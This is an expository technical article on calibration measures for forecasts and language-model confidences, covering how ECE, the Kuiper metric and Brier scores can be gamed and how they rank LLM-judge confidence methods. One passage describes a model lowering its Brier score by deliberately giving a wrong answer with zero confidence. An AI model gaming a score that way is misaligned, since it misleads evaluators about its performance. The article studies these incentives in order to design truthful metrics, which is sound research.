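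A measure that is always 0 is truthful, and so is the Brier score, but neither measures calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster of fair coin flips has a Brier score of 0.25, however many flips there are. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced truthfulness as a requirement for calibration measures, therefore combines it with two others, completeness and soundness. A measure is complete if the average error of calibrated forecasts tends to 0 as the sample grows, and sound if the error of miscalibrated forecasts does not.

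### The constant forecast against ECE and the Kuiper metric

Suppose 1,000 events have true probabilities spaced evenly from 1/3 to 2/3. The table gives the expected value of several metrics for an honest forecaster and for two forecasters who each report the same number for every event.

| Metric | Honest reports | Always 0.5 | Always 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, each reported value separately | 0.48 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
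| Binned ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Kuiper metric, ties merged | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Kuiper metric, ties in random order | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| Brier score | 0.2407 | 0.2500 | 0.2501 |

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) uses this case to show that ECE isn't truthful. The honest reports are all different, so the observed frequency at each one is 0 or 1, which is at least 1/3 away from the report. More data don't help, because the new reports are all different too. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 groups all 1,000 outcomes together and gets an ECE near 0. Always reporting 0.51 is miscalibrated, but it also gives a much lower ECE than honest reporting.

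Binning reduces the problem but does not remove it. Five of the 15 bins cover the range from 1/3 to 2/3, and each contains 200 honest reports. The honest forecaster's error is therefore noisier, because it is computed from samples of 200 reports rather than the constant forecaster's single sample of 1,000.

Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all reports with their average never raises ECE, binned ECE, smooth calibration error or the distance from calibration, whatever the outcomes. This is because each metric is at least the difference between the average report and the observed frequency, and reporting the average every time gives exactly that difference.

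Their theorem doesn't cover the Kuiper metric, but the same argument works if the analyst merges ties. As noted earlier, the metric is at least the absolute value of the last cumulative difference. A constant report forms a single group, so its Kuiper metric equals that absolute value.

The size of the gain follows from the random walk described earlier. With honest and distinct reports, the expected range is 2√(2/π), or about 1.60 noise scales. Reporting the average true probability for every event leaves the sum of the reports, and so the last cumulative difference, unchanged. This difference is approximately normal with a standard deviation of one noise scale, and its absolute value averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. The dishonest report therefore halves the expected Kuiper metric and lowers the expected KS metric by about a third, from 1.25 to 0.80 noise scales.

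If the analyst orders ties randomly instead, the constant report again produces a random walk of 1,000 steps, and the gain disappears. The steps are slightly larger than the honest forecaster's. If the true probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1, always reporting 0.5 would raise the expected Kuiper metric by about 22% compared with honest reporting.

Merging ties also favours coarse confidences even when the forecaster is honest, because it lowers the part of the Kuiper metric that comes from chance. A model's stated percentages would therefore tend to have a lower Kuiper metric than confidences computed from its word probabilities, even if both were perfectly calibrated.

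Under the Kuiper metric, the gain from reporting the same probability for every event shrinks as the sample grows, from about 0.012 with 1,000 events to about 0.0012 with 100,000. The gain therefore matters mainly when two methods differ by no more than one or two noise scales.

### Forecasting one event at a time

A weather forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, and can use this to manipulate the metric more effectively. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with blocks of three events. The first is a fair coin flip, the second never happens and the third always does. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 1,000 blocks, the flips rarely split evenly, so the honest forecaster's ECE averages 0.0042.

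A strategic forecaster also reports 0.5 for the flip. If the outcome is 1, the forecaster then reports 0.5 for the event that never happens, and if it is 0, the forecaster reports 0.5 for the event that always happens. Each block contributes one outcome of 1 and one of 0 at a confidence of 0.5, so ECE is exactly 0 for every possible sequence of flips. The Kuiper metric is also 0 if the analyst merges ties. With ties in random order, it averages about 0.0093 for the strategic forecaster and 0.0084 for the honest one, so the strategy no longer lowers it.

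The truthfulness gap compares the honest forecaster's expected error with the lowest that any strategy can achieve on the same events. Haghtalab and colleagues add up errors over all T predictions instead of averaging them. For smooth calibration error and the distance from calibration, they find cases in which the honest forecaster's total grows like √T while a strategic forecaster's is 0. For ECE, the honest total can grow in proportion to T, so the gap per prediction doesn't shrink as T grows. Whenever the events are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, some strategy reduces the total smooth calibration error from about √T to a power of the logarithm of T.

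Their solution is to keep each prediction with probability 1/2, compute the smooth calibration error of the predictions kept, and average over all possible selections. A strategic forecaster can no longer rely on two errors cancelling, because the selection may include only one of them. In the example with 1,000 blocks, the honest and strategic forecasters both have an average error of about 0.0030 per prediction. In general, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy can achieve. A drawback is that even perfectly calibrated forecasts usually have an error above 0.

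Smooth calibration error gives little protection to people who act on forecasts. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* therefore applies the same subsampling to step calibration error, which is the largest absolute value, over all cut-offs α, of

Σ (outcome − report), summed over all reports up to α

This is the KS metric with ties merged, multiplied by the number of predictions. It has the same weakness as the KS metric, but after subsampling, honest reports score within a constant factor of the best strategy if the events are independent. The same must hold for a subsampled Kuiper metric, since the Kuiper metric is always between one and two times the KS metric.

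The guarantee doesn't extend to every sequence of events. Suppose the first event has probability 0.5. After each outcome of 1, the next probability is slightly higher, and after each 0 it is slightly lower. Each change is half the size of the one before, so later changes never completely undo an earlier one. At the end, every honest report below the final probability had outcome 1, and every report above it had outcome 0. With 1,000 events, the honest forecaster's Kuiper metric is at least about 0.25, while always reporting 0.5 gives about 0.013. The paper proves that any complete measure that limits users' regret has this problem. However, the example requires unrealistically precise probabilities, and the problem largely disappears if each one includes a little random noise.

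The same paper describes forecasters who gain by exaggerating their uncertainty. In one example, half the events have probability 0.2 and half have probability 0.8, but the forecaster reports 0.4 and 0.6. U-calibration measures the most that any user could regret relying on the forecasts instead of the best constant forecast, and this strategy almost always gets an error of 0 on it. The Kuiper metric isn't vulnerable to it because it compares each report with the outcomes of the events that received that report, and it would be about 0.1 here.

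Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful when forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast. To see why, suppose that ten fair coin flips precede ten events that are certain to happen. Once in 1,024 times, all ten flips come out 0. An honest forecaster then has ten reports of 0.5 with no 1s among the outcomes, which looks miscalibrated, followed by ten correct reports of 1. Someone who keeps reporting 0.5 has ten 0s and ten 1s at that confidence, which looks perfectly calibrated. For long enough sequences, a complete and sound measure must give the calibrated-looking record a lower error. If the measure also ignores the order of events, a forecaster can therefore lower their expected error by deviating only in this rare case. The full proof also covers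 measures that depend on the order. The unavoidable gain may be tiny, since the proof guarantees only an amount that shrinks exponentially with the number of events.

### A perfectly truthful measure for a fixed set of cases

A calibration metric can be exactly truthful when the forecaster makes all the reports before seeing any outcome, as on a benchmark. One such metric is the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) of Hartline and colleagues. It splits the confidence scale at a point q, sums outcome minus confidence on each side, divides both sums by the total number of predictions n, and adds their squares. ATB is the average of this total over all q from 0 to 1.

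The sum below q, divided by n, is a cumulative difference. If C(q) stands for this value and C_n for the last cumulative difference, then

ATB = average over q of [ C(q)² + (C_n − C(q))² ]

ATB therefore uses the same running total as the Kuiper metric, but averages its squares instead of taking its range. In the running example, ignoring noise, ATB is 0 for Method A, 0.0005 for Method B and 0.0027 for Method C, and the Kuiper metric ranks them in the same order.

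ATB is truthful because the variances of independent outcomes add up. If the reports are honest, the sum on each side of q has mean 0, and its expected square is the total of p(1 − p) over the cases on that side. Adding the two sides gives the total over all cases, wherever the split is. For any reports, the expected value is

expected ATB = (ATB with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes) + (1/n²) Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

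The forecaster can't change the last term, and honest reports reduce the first to 0. Honest reports don't always minimize the expected squared binned ECE, because it divides each bin's squared sum by the number of predictions in the bin. Every bin then adds a similar amount of noise, so a forecaster can lower the expected score by using fewer bins. Hartline and colleagues show that the squared binned error becomes truthful if all bins hold the same number of predictions and the analyst breaks ties at random.

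In the example with 1,000 events, ATB averages 0.00024 for the honest forecaster, 0.00024 for "always 0.5" and 0.00034 for "always 0.51". Honest forecasts only tie with the best constant forecast. They do strictly better if the events are a random sample from a larger population, but only by about 0.00001, which is far less than the random variation in ATB. So under ATB a forecaster no longer gains by hiding information, but gains very little by providing it.

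ATB has two other limits. It isn't truthful when forecasters see outcomes as they go, since the strategy with blocks of three events reduces it to 0. It is also closely tied to the distance from calibration, so, like that metric, it can be small even when relying on the forecasts leads to bad decisions. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with confidences of 0.749 and 0.751, following the confidences doubled the user's loss, but ATB is only 0.00014, which is less than the 0.00019 that perfectly calibrated reports of 0.75 would average from noise alone.

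### When the model also chooses the answer

These definitions assume the events are fixed, but a language model's confidence usually concerns an answer that the model chose. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, point out that a truthful measure for yes/no events stops being truthful when applied to a classifier's top prediction. A classifier that changes its top class also changes which outcome counts as correct.

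A model that states its confidence separately from its answer could game the Brier score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right, giving that answer with a confidence of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.24. Giving an answer that is certainly wrong, with a confidence of 0, has a Brier score of 0 and no calibration error. Because the Brier score is proper, the model minimizes its expected score for a given answer by stating the probability that the answer is right, but it can still lower its score by choosing a worse answer.

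Lu and colleagues correct for this by adding a penalty for wrong answers. Adding 1 for each wrong answer to the squared difference gives an expected loss of

(1 − q) + q(1 − q) = 1 − q²

where q is the probability that the chosen answer is right and the confidence is honest. The loss is 0.64 for the answer with a 60% chance and 1 for the one that is certainly wrong, so the best choice is the most probable answer. In their calibration measure, the penalty is the share of wrong answers divided by n, which is too small to affect the result in large samples.

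### Diagnostic or incentive

One objection, which has some force, is that a calibration metric is a diagnostic tool, so its truthfulness matters only when forecasters know their score and want to improve it. A trained image classifier doesn't change its confidences to suit the metric. The sequential strategies require feedback between predictions, which a language model answering a benchmark normally doesn't get. A significance test also remains valid when the metric isn't truthful, because it checks only whether the error exceeds what chance would produce.

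But people respond to the metric even if the model doesn't. Lu and colleagues write that "a calibration error creates incentives". Someone who tries several prompts, confidence scales or training checkpoints and keeps the one with the lowest error is looking for the same reports that a dishonest forecaster would choose. The Kuiper metric with ties merged never ranks the honest reports on the 1,000 events above a constant report equal to their average, whatever the outcomes. The constant report scores exactly the absolute value of the last cumulative difference, which is the same for both, and the honest reports can't score lower than that.

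Lu and colleagues also tested how this affects rankings. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, applied temperature scaling to checkpoints saved during training, and measured the calibration error with 5 to 2,000 bins. With the usual binned errors, more accurate checkpoints could look better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. With the truthful errors, more accurate checkpoints had lower errors for every number of bins tested.

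That stability is weaker evidence about calibration than it seems. The paper proves that the expected truthful error of a calibrated classifier equals a proper score divided by the sample size, so truthful errors rank nearly calibrated classifiers mostly by how informative their predictions are. The paper also warns that its ranking guarantee may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, because their confidences can be badly miscalibrated.

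A complete calibration measure has to approach 0 both for a forecaster who knows every true probability and for one who always reports the overall frequency, so in large samples it can't distinguish them, whereas a proper score can. In the example with 1,000 events, the honest forecaster's Brier score is better than that of "always 0.5" by 0.0093, about three times the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores. But a proper score doesn't separate miscalibration from a lack of information, so the common advice is to report a calibration metric and a proper score together.

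Gokul and colleagues combine the two in a single formula:

(the part of the calibration error above a threshold) + λ · Brier score

The threshold keeps sampling noise from counting as calibration error, and the small weight λ on the Brier score penalizes dishonest reports. Both the threshold and λ shrink as the sample grows, and for long sequences the honest forecaster's expected value is within a factor very close to 1 of the best achievable. But the threshold can be large at ordinary sample sizes. For example, the theorem allows a threshold of n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 predictions, so Method C's error of 0.06 would count as zero.

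## When ECE and the Kuiper metric prefer different methods

ECE and the Kuiper metric ranked Methods B and C in opposite orders, but that example was artificial. Few studies compute both metrics on the same answers, which is necessary to find out how often this happens in practice. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) computed both in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, for language models that judge other models' answers.

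A judge model reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use its verdicts to rank models and reward them during training. If the judge's confidence is calibrated, they can accept its confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger model or a person. The outcome is 1 if the judge picks the answer that the data set marks as correct or that people preferred.

### Four confidence methods and four data sets

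The simplest method is stated (or "verbalized") confidence, in which the judge gives its verdict and then a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the verdict is to be right.

Self-consistency runs the judge ten times on the same pair of answers and uses the share of runs that agree with a verdict as the confidence in that verdict. Majority vote also uses ten runs but always takes the most common verdict. If seven of the ten runs choose the first answer, the majority verdict gets a confidence of 0.7. Both methods take about ten times as much compute as a single run.

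The fourth method is a linear probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The probe multiplies each number in one layer's hidden state by a fitted weight and adds up the results. Radharapu and colleagues chose the weights that gave the lowest Brier score on 4,000 verdicts whose outcomes they knew, and set outputs below 0 to 0 and outputs above 1 to 1. The probe needs only one run of the judge, but it requires access to the hidden states and labelled data. The other three methods use no labels, so a fairer comparison would have included stated confidence recalibrated on the same 4,000 verdicts.

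Three of the eight judges, Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, were general models. Another three were versions of these that an earlier project, J1, had trained to judge. The last two, Llama Scout and GPT-OSS 20B, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word.

| Data set | Pairs | Contents | Average accuracy of the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 10,200 | People's preferences between chatbot answers | 63% |
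| PPE Correctness | 12,700 | Right and wrong answers in science, maths, coding, general knowledge and instruction following | 67% |
| JudgeBench | 620 | Right and wrong answers in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding | 67% |
| RewardBench | about 3,000 | Mostly chat, with some safety, coding and reasoning | 86% |

The 4,000 training verdicts came from the two PPE sets, and the tests on those sets used other pairs from the same sources. The probe was not trained on JudgeBench or RewardBench.

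### Where the metrics agree

In 32 comparisons (eight judges on each of four data sets), the probe has the lowest Kuiper metric 23 times and the lowest ECE 20 times. The next table counts how often the same method is best on both metrics.

| Data set | Probe wins on both | Another method wins on both | Winner changes | Tie on Kuiper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| PPE Preference | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
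| JudgeBench | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RewardBench | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Many of the probe's wins are too large for the choice of metric to matter. On PPE Correctness with Llama 70B, the probe has a Kuiper metric of 0.017 and an ECE of 0.025. Stated confidence has 0.135 and 0.131, and self-consistency has 0.211 and 0.208.

ECE and the Kuiper metric also agree on most of the rankings below first place. Four methods give six pairs for each judge and data set, or 192 in all. The two metrics order 21 of these pairs differently, and four more pairs are tied on one of the metrics. Seven of the 21 are between self-consistency and majority vote, which are nearly the same method.

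### Most of the reversals are within sampling noise

The table lists the five cases where ECE and the Kuiper metric prefer different methods, with values written as Kuiper/ECE. The last column gives the noise scale, calculated as if every confidence equalled the judge's accuracy.

| Judge and data set | Best by Kuiper | Best by ECE | Lead on Kuiper | Lead on ECE | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
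| GPT-OSS 20B, PPE Correctness | Probe, 0.069/0.119 | Self-consistency, 0.093/0.098 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.004 to 0.006 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, JudgeBench | Probe, 0.060/0.126 | Majority vote, 0.074/0.100 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| Llama Scout, RewardBench | Probe, 0.068/0.088 | Stated, 0.074/0.067 | 0.006 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, RewardBench | Self-consistency, 0.017/0.025 | Stated, 0.020/0.019 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
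| Llama 70B, RewardBench | Stated, 0.035/0.045 | Majority vote, 0.040/0.041 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

A perfectly calibrated classifier has an average Kuiper metric of about 1.6 noise scales. With confidences near 0.8 and no weights, that is 0.026 for JudgeBench's 620 pairs and 0.012 for RewardBench's 3,000. Chance produces a similar binned ECE, about 0.028 on JudgeBench and 0.013 on RewardBench, if the confidences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and so fill five bins.

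A difference between two methods is noisier than either value. If the errors of the two estimates are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.4 noise scales. In the last four rows, the lead on the Kuiper metric is less than one noise scale, so a new sample of the same size could easily change which method scores better. Only the first reversal, GPT-OSS on PPE Correctness, has leads of several noise scales on both metrics.

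The two metrics disagree in a different way for Llama 8B on JudgeBench. The probe does best on both. Self-consistency and stated confidence are tied on ECE (0.193 and 0.188), since a difference of 0.005 is negligible with 620 pairs. But self-consistency is far better on the Kuiper metric (0.077 against 0.205), and the difference of 0.128 is about six times the noise scale of 0.020.

### The one clear reversal depends on which probe result is right

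Several other probe results in the study's appendix don't fit well with the main ones. One table compares loss functions for training the probe, including the Brier loss used in the main experiment. For GPT-OSS, the probe with this loss has 0.100/0.133 on PPE Correctness and 0.099/0.146 on JudgeBench. With these values, the winner on both metrics would be self-consistency on PPE Correctness and majority vote on JudgeBench. Two of the five reversals, including the only clear one, would disappear.

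Another table splits PPE Correctness into its five subjects. For both GPT-OSS and Llama Scout, the probe's results on the general-knowledge questions match its results on the whole data set to four decimals, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. Pooling groups can cancel errors but can't add any, so with the same bins, ECE on the whole set can't exceed the average over the subjects, weighted by size. The subjects seem to be about equally large, because Llama 8B's stated confidence has an ECE of 0.174 both overall and averaged over the subjects. For GPT-OSS's probe, the average over the subjects is 0.102, below the 0.119 reported for the whole set. If 0.102 is the true upper limit, self-consistency's lead on ECE is at most 0.004.

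The same check fails for Llama 8B's probe, where the average is 0.045 and the overall value is 0.075. The tables therefore probably come from different training runs or different test pairs. The reversal might still be real, but it is about as large as the unexplained differences between tables.

For GPT-OSS, whether the probe or self-consistency is better calibrated overall also depends on the mix of questions. Self-consistency is better on both metrics for the science, maths and instruction-following questions. But on coding questions, where the judge is right only 53% of the time, the probe is better, with 0.047/0.049 against 0.277/0.276 for self-consistency.

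### Curve shape and confidence weights

For stated confidence, the two metrics are usually close, because judges that state their confidence are mostly overconfident and errors in one direction don't cancel. For the probe, ECE is higher than the Kuiper metric in 31 of the 32 comparisons. One reason could be that the probe's calibration curve crosses the diagonal, since a single crossing can make the unweighted Kuiper metric as low as half of ECE.

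A single crossing can't explain three of the study's 128 results, in which the Kuiper metric is below half of ECE. For Llama 8B's self-consistency on JudgeBench, for example, half of ECE is 0.097 and the Kuiper metric is 0.077. These results need several crossings or another cause, such as the weighting in the study's version of the metric. Radharapu and colleagues multiply each difference between outcome and confidence by the confidence. They argue that errors at high confidence matter most because users keep confident verdicts and send the others elsewhere.

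Weighting by confidence can have a large effect on the Kuiper metric. Suppose half of a judge's verdicts have confidence 0.2 and half have 0.8. In one case, the judge is calibrated at 0.8 but right 40% of the time at 0.2. In the other, it is calibrated at 0.2 but right only 60% of the time at 0.8. ECE and the unweighted Kuiper metric are 0.10 in both cases. If each verdict is weighted by its confidence and the result is divided by the total weight, the Kuiper metric is 0.04 in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

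The weights therefore favour the probe, which is underconfident at low confidences when it is too cautious, over stated confidence, which is overconfident at high confidences. For Llama 8B on PPE Correctness, the Kuiper metric is 3.9 times smaller for the probe than for stated confidence (0.047 against 0.182), but ECE is only 2.3 times smaller (0.075 against 0.174). A verdict whose probe output was cut off at 0 contributes nothing to the weighted metric, even if the judge was right.

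The two metrics alone don't show how much of a difference comes from crossings and how much from weights. Dividing ECE into overconfidence and underconfidence is more direct, and *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) does this without bins. The method fits a recalibration function on part of the data and applies it to the rest. It takes outcome minus confidence where the function would raise a confidence, and confidence minus outcome where it would lower one. The average of these values estimates ECE. The function affects this estimate only through the direction in which it moves each confidence. A wrong direction can only lower the estimate's expected value, which therefore never exceeds the true ECE. The raised confidences' contribution to the average estimates underconfidence, and the lowered confidences' contribution estimates overconfidence. ECE is the sum of these two parts, and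 if the calibration curve crosses the diagonal once, the unweighted Kuiper metric is the larger of them.

### The printed formula doesn't match the results

With weights, the analyst must also choose what to divide by. The formula that Radharapu and colleagues print divides by the number of verdicts, n, while Guy and colleagues divide by the total weight. The choice matters for the running example:

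| Version of the Kuiper metric | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| Weights equal to confidence, divided by n | 0.0225 | 0.0396 |
| Weights equal to confidence, divided by total weight | 0.0375 | 0.06 |

Dividing by n mixes the size of the error with the average confidence, so Method C's constant error of 0.06 becomes 0.04. It also makes the Kuiper metric lower than the population ECE for any classifier, apart from noise, because every weight is at most 1. But stated confidence has a Kuiper metric above its ECE in 22 of the 32 comparisons. In some of these, opposite errors could cancel inside a bin and lower ECE. That explanation doesn't work well for self-consistency, because ten runs allow only eleven different confidences and almost every one has its own bin. Yet Llama Scout's self-consistency has a Kuiper metric of 0.353 and an ECE of 0.329 on PPE Preference.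 Dividing by the total weight instead of n can raise the Kuiper metric above ECE if the overconfidence is greatest at high confidences.

The appendix has stronger evidence that the reported values don't come from the printed formula. One of the alternative probes for Llama 70B has a Kuiper metric of 0.60 on RewardBench, where this judge is right 89% of the time. In the printed formula, a right verdict with confidence s raises the sum by s(1 − s), which is at most 0.25, and a wrong one lowers it by at most 1. After division by n, the sum can rise by at most 0.25 in total and fall by at most the error rate, 0.11, so the metric can't exceed 0.25. Dividing by the total weight instead of n fits all these results, but the study doesn't confirm that it does this.

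The same probe has the largest disagreement between the metrics in the study. On PPE Preference, its Kuiper metric of 0.553 is the worst of the five probes for that judge, but its ECE of 0.099 is the third best. Values so far apart are hard to get from the same verdicts. One possible cause is that some ECE code leaves out predictions with a confidence of exactly 0, because its lowest bin contains only confidences above 0. If most of this probe's outputs were below 0 and were clipped to 0, ECE would have covered only a minority of its verdicts.

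It is also unclear how the code handles ties. The printed formula assumes that all confidences are different, but ties are likely when ten runs can produce only eleven values or when judges state round numbers, as they tend to do. If the code leaves tied verdicts in the order of the data file, the Kuiper metric for these methods includes extra noise that the probe mostly avoids because its confidences are mostly distinct. This noise could matter for the small leads on JudgeBench.

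### Is the Kuiper metric more stable?

Radharapu and colleagues use the Kuiper metric as their main measure because they consider it "the most stable of the two metrics". They argue that ECE depends on the bins. That is true, but they use only one set of bins, ten of equal width, so their results don't test the claim. Both metrics also barely varied across three random divisions of the PPE data.

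The main tables and the appendix both report results for the Brier probe, covering three judges on four data sets. The probes were supposed to be of the same kind, so comparing the results gives a rough test of whether the Kuiper metric is more stable than ECE. On average, the Kuiper metric differs by 0.022 between the two sets of results, and ECE differs by 0.024. The Kuiper metric was no more stable in relative terms either. For GPT-OSS on JudgeBench, it rose by 64% while ECE rose by 15%.

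The Kuiper metric also varies with the prompt. The appendix reports the metric for stated confidence under four prompts, which differ in the confidence scale (0 to 1 or 0 to 100) and in whether they ask the judge to express uncertainty while reasoning. For the J1 version of Llama 8B, the metric ranges from 0.171 to 0.262 across the prompts. For the original Llama 8B, changing the scale from 0 to 1 to 0 to 100 lowered it from 0.188 to 0.143 when the judge was also asked to express uncertainty. Both differences are larger than any lead in the five reversals.

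### Why the probe loses on RewardBench

On RewardBench, the probe has the highest ECE of the four methods for six of the eight judges. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probe's low confidence estimates. The judges are right more often on RewardBench, so stated confidence, which is too high on difficult data, happens to be about right there.

The accuracies in the appendix support the second half of this explanation. If a judge is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. For the J1 version of Llama 8B, this gives:

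| Data set | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.549 | 0.263 | 0.81 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.602 | 0.213 | 0.82 |
| PPE Preference | 0.605 | 0.188 | 0.79 |
| RewardBench | 0.844 | 0.007 | 0.85 |

The judge's confidence hardly changes while its accuracy rises by 30 percentage points. Its Kuiper metric on RewardBench is 0.009, below the average of about 0.011 for a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same accuracy, but this is due more to the data set being easy than to the judge being well calibrated.

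The probe has a similar problem. It learned from verdicts that were right about 60% of the time. If it is underconfident throughout RewardBench, its ECE of 0.190 there implies an average confidence of about 0.65. That would mean its confidence rose by about 0.05 while the judge's accuracy rose by 0.24. The probe has the lowest Kuiper metric on RewardBench only for Llama Scout, which is right 62% of the time there, much closer to its accuracy on the training data.

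Radharapu and colleagues suggest that the probe's caution is desirable where false positives are especially harmful. They found that its most confident verdicts are more accurate than verdicts with high stated confidence, though there are fewer of them. But if the caution comes from the accuracy of the training data, it isn't a general property of probes. A probe trained on easy questions could be overconfident on hard ones.

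The loss function also changes the level. Focal loss is a variant of cross-entropy that concentrates on the examples the probe predicts worst, and it can also weight right verdicts more than wrong ones. For Llama 70B, a version that gives right verdicts three times the weight has 0.035/0.044 on RewardBench, compared with 0.117/0.120 for the Brier probe. On PPE Correctness, the Brier probe is better, with 0.032/0.037 against 0.050/0.051. Weighting right verdicts more raises the confidences, which improves calibration on an easy data set and worsens it elsewhere.

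Some of these confidences barely distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, and neither ECE nor the Kuiper metric measures this. On JudgeBench, the probe lowers the ECE of the J1 version of Llama 8B from 0.263 to 0.135, but the probe's AUROC is only 0.554, compared with 0.535 for stated confidence and 0.5 for guessing.

### Other studies of judges

Other recent work on judges mostly uses one metric or the other. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) evaluates 14 models on JudgeBench with ECE, a variant with adaptive bins, the largest gap in any bin, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, but not the Kuiper metric. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) sorts questions by how many steps an agent took, keeps a running total of outcome minus average accuracy, and uses the range of that total to show whether longer searches are less successful. The number of steps isn't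 a probability, so ECE can't be computed for comparison.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) is closer to the study of probes, as its judge outputs a confidence on five data sets that include RewardBench and PPE Preference. It computes the Kuiper metric separately for groups of comparisons, such as those where the first answer is longer, and takes the largest value. Its main results include this value, accuracy and the logarithmic score, but not ECE. It also addresses a problem with the results for probes by counting a group as clearly miscalibrated only if its Kuiper metric exceeds 4.71 noise scales, which has a P-value of about 0.00001.

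Each test covers one data set, with the comparisons grouped by the position of the answers, their length or the model that wrote them. After the recalibration method proposed in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, 12 of the 14 tests were below the threshold. The two exceptions were the tests by length on the two largest data sets, with 53,800 and 73,900 comparisons, where even small errors are detectable. The method adjusts the judge's stated confidence using labelled data and numerical representations of the answers, so it is a natural alternative to probes. It reduced the logarithmic score on RewardBench from 0.36 to 0.21.

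Small test sets are a more basic obstacle to comparing metrics. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies whether recalibration carries over between subjects for eight judges, with 24 verdicts in each test set. With four equal-count bins, each bin has six verdicts, and a perfectly calibrated judge with confidences of 0.8 would have an average binned ECE of 0.13. Its average Kuiper metric would be close to that, at most 0.13 (1.6 noise scales). The study therefore relies mainly on the Brier and logarithmic scores and interprets ECE only in aggregate across many test sets.

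## When ECE and the Brier score prefer different methods

ECE and the Kuiper metric measure only miscalibration, which helps explain why they usually agreed about the judge models. The Brier score also improves when confidences better separate right answers from wrong ones, and it depends on how often the model is right. It can therefore rank methods in the opposite order from ECE even when sampling noise is small.

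### Two sources of disagreement

When two methods assign confidences to the same answers, the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition is the same for both. The difference between their Brier scores is then

difference in reliability − difference in resolution

and ECE reflects only the first of these. As noted earlier, a gap of 0.10 at every confidence adds only 0.01 to the Brier score. A method makes up for that if it divides the answers into two equal groups whose accuracies are 10 percentage points above and below the average, which gives a resolution of 0.1² = 0.01.

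If the answers come from different models, the uncertainty terms differ too. A more accurate model can then get a better Brier score even if its confidences are less useful, like the earlier model that reported 99% for every answer.

### Low ECE from uninformative confidences

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found that ECE and the Brier score clearly ranked confidence methods differently on the same answers. They tested five Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics problems, and compared three methods. The first asked the model to choose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and mapped each label to a fixed probability. The second was a linear probe on the model's hidden states, trained to predict whether sampled answers would disagree. The third measured agreement among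 ten sampled answers. All three were available for 842 test questions, and the models answered 28% of these correctly.

| Confidence method | ECE, 15 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Linear probe | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The Brier score ranks the three methods in the opposite order to ECE. Agreement is 0.006 worse than the stated label on reliability but 0.032 better on resolution. Always reporting the overall accuracy would give a Brier score of 0.202, and all three methods score lower than that, so they all contain some information.

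Stated confidence has a low ECE because it stays near the base rate, the share of answers that are right. Ghosh and colleagues had recalibrated the confidences used in this comparison separately for each combination of model and task. In nine of the ten combinations, the recalibrated stated confidence never exceeds 0.5, so someone who accepts only answers above 0.5 would accept almost none. Agreement puts 86 answers above 0.5 that stated confidence puts below it, and the reverse happens for only 9.

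The recalibration probably matters a great deal here. When the same models stated a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 87% of their responses were 90 or higher, which would be extreme overconfidence at an accuracy anywhere near 28%. Recalibration also raises the resolution of every method in the table, because it moves the confidences for each combination of model and task towards the accuracy of that combination. Over all test questions, the correlation between stated confidence and the probe was 0.09 before recalibration and 0.83 afterwards, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute the higher figure mostly to differences in difficulty. Stated confidence may therefore be even worse at identifying errors within a single task than its resolution of 0.032 suggests.

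Sampling noise affects the ECE column more than the others. With 842 questions, a perfectly calibrated method that used only the lower half of the scale would have a binned ECE of about 0.03 by chance, so there is little evidence that stated confidence is miscalibrated. For agreement, which uses the whole scale, chance would give about 0.04, well below the observed 0.070. Ghosh and colleagues found ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043 in their planned test, which used a different set of questions for each method. Those differences were within noise.

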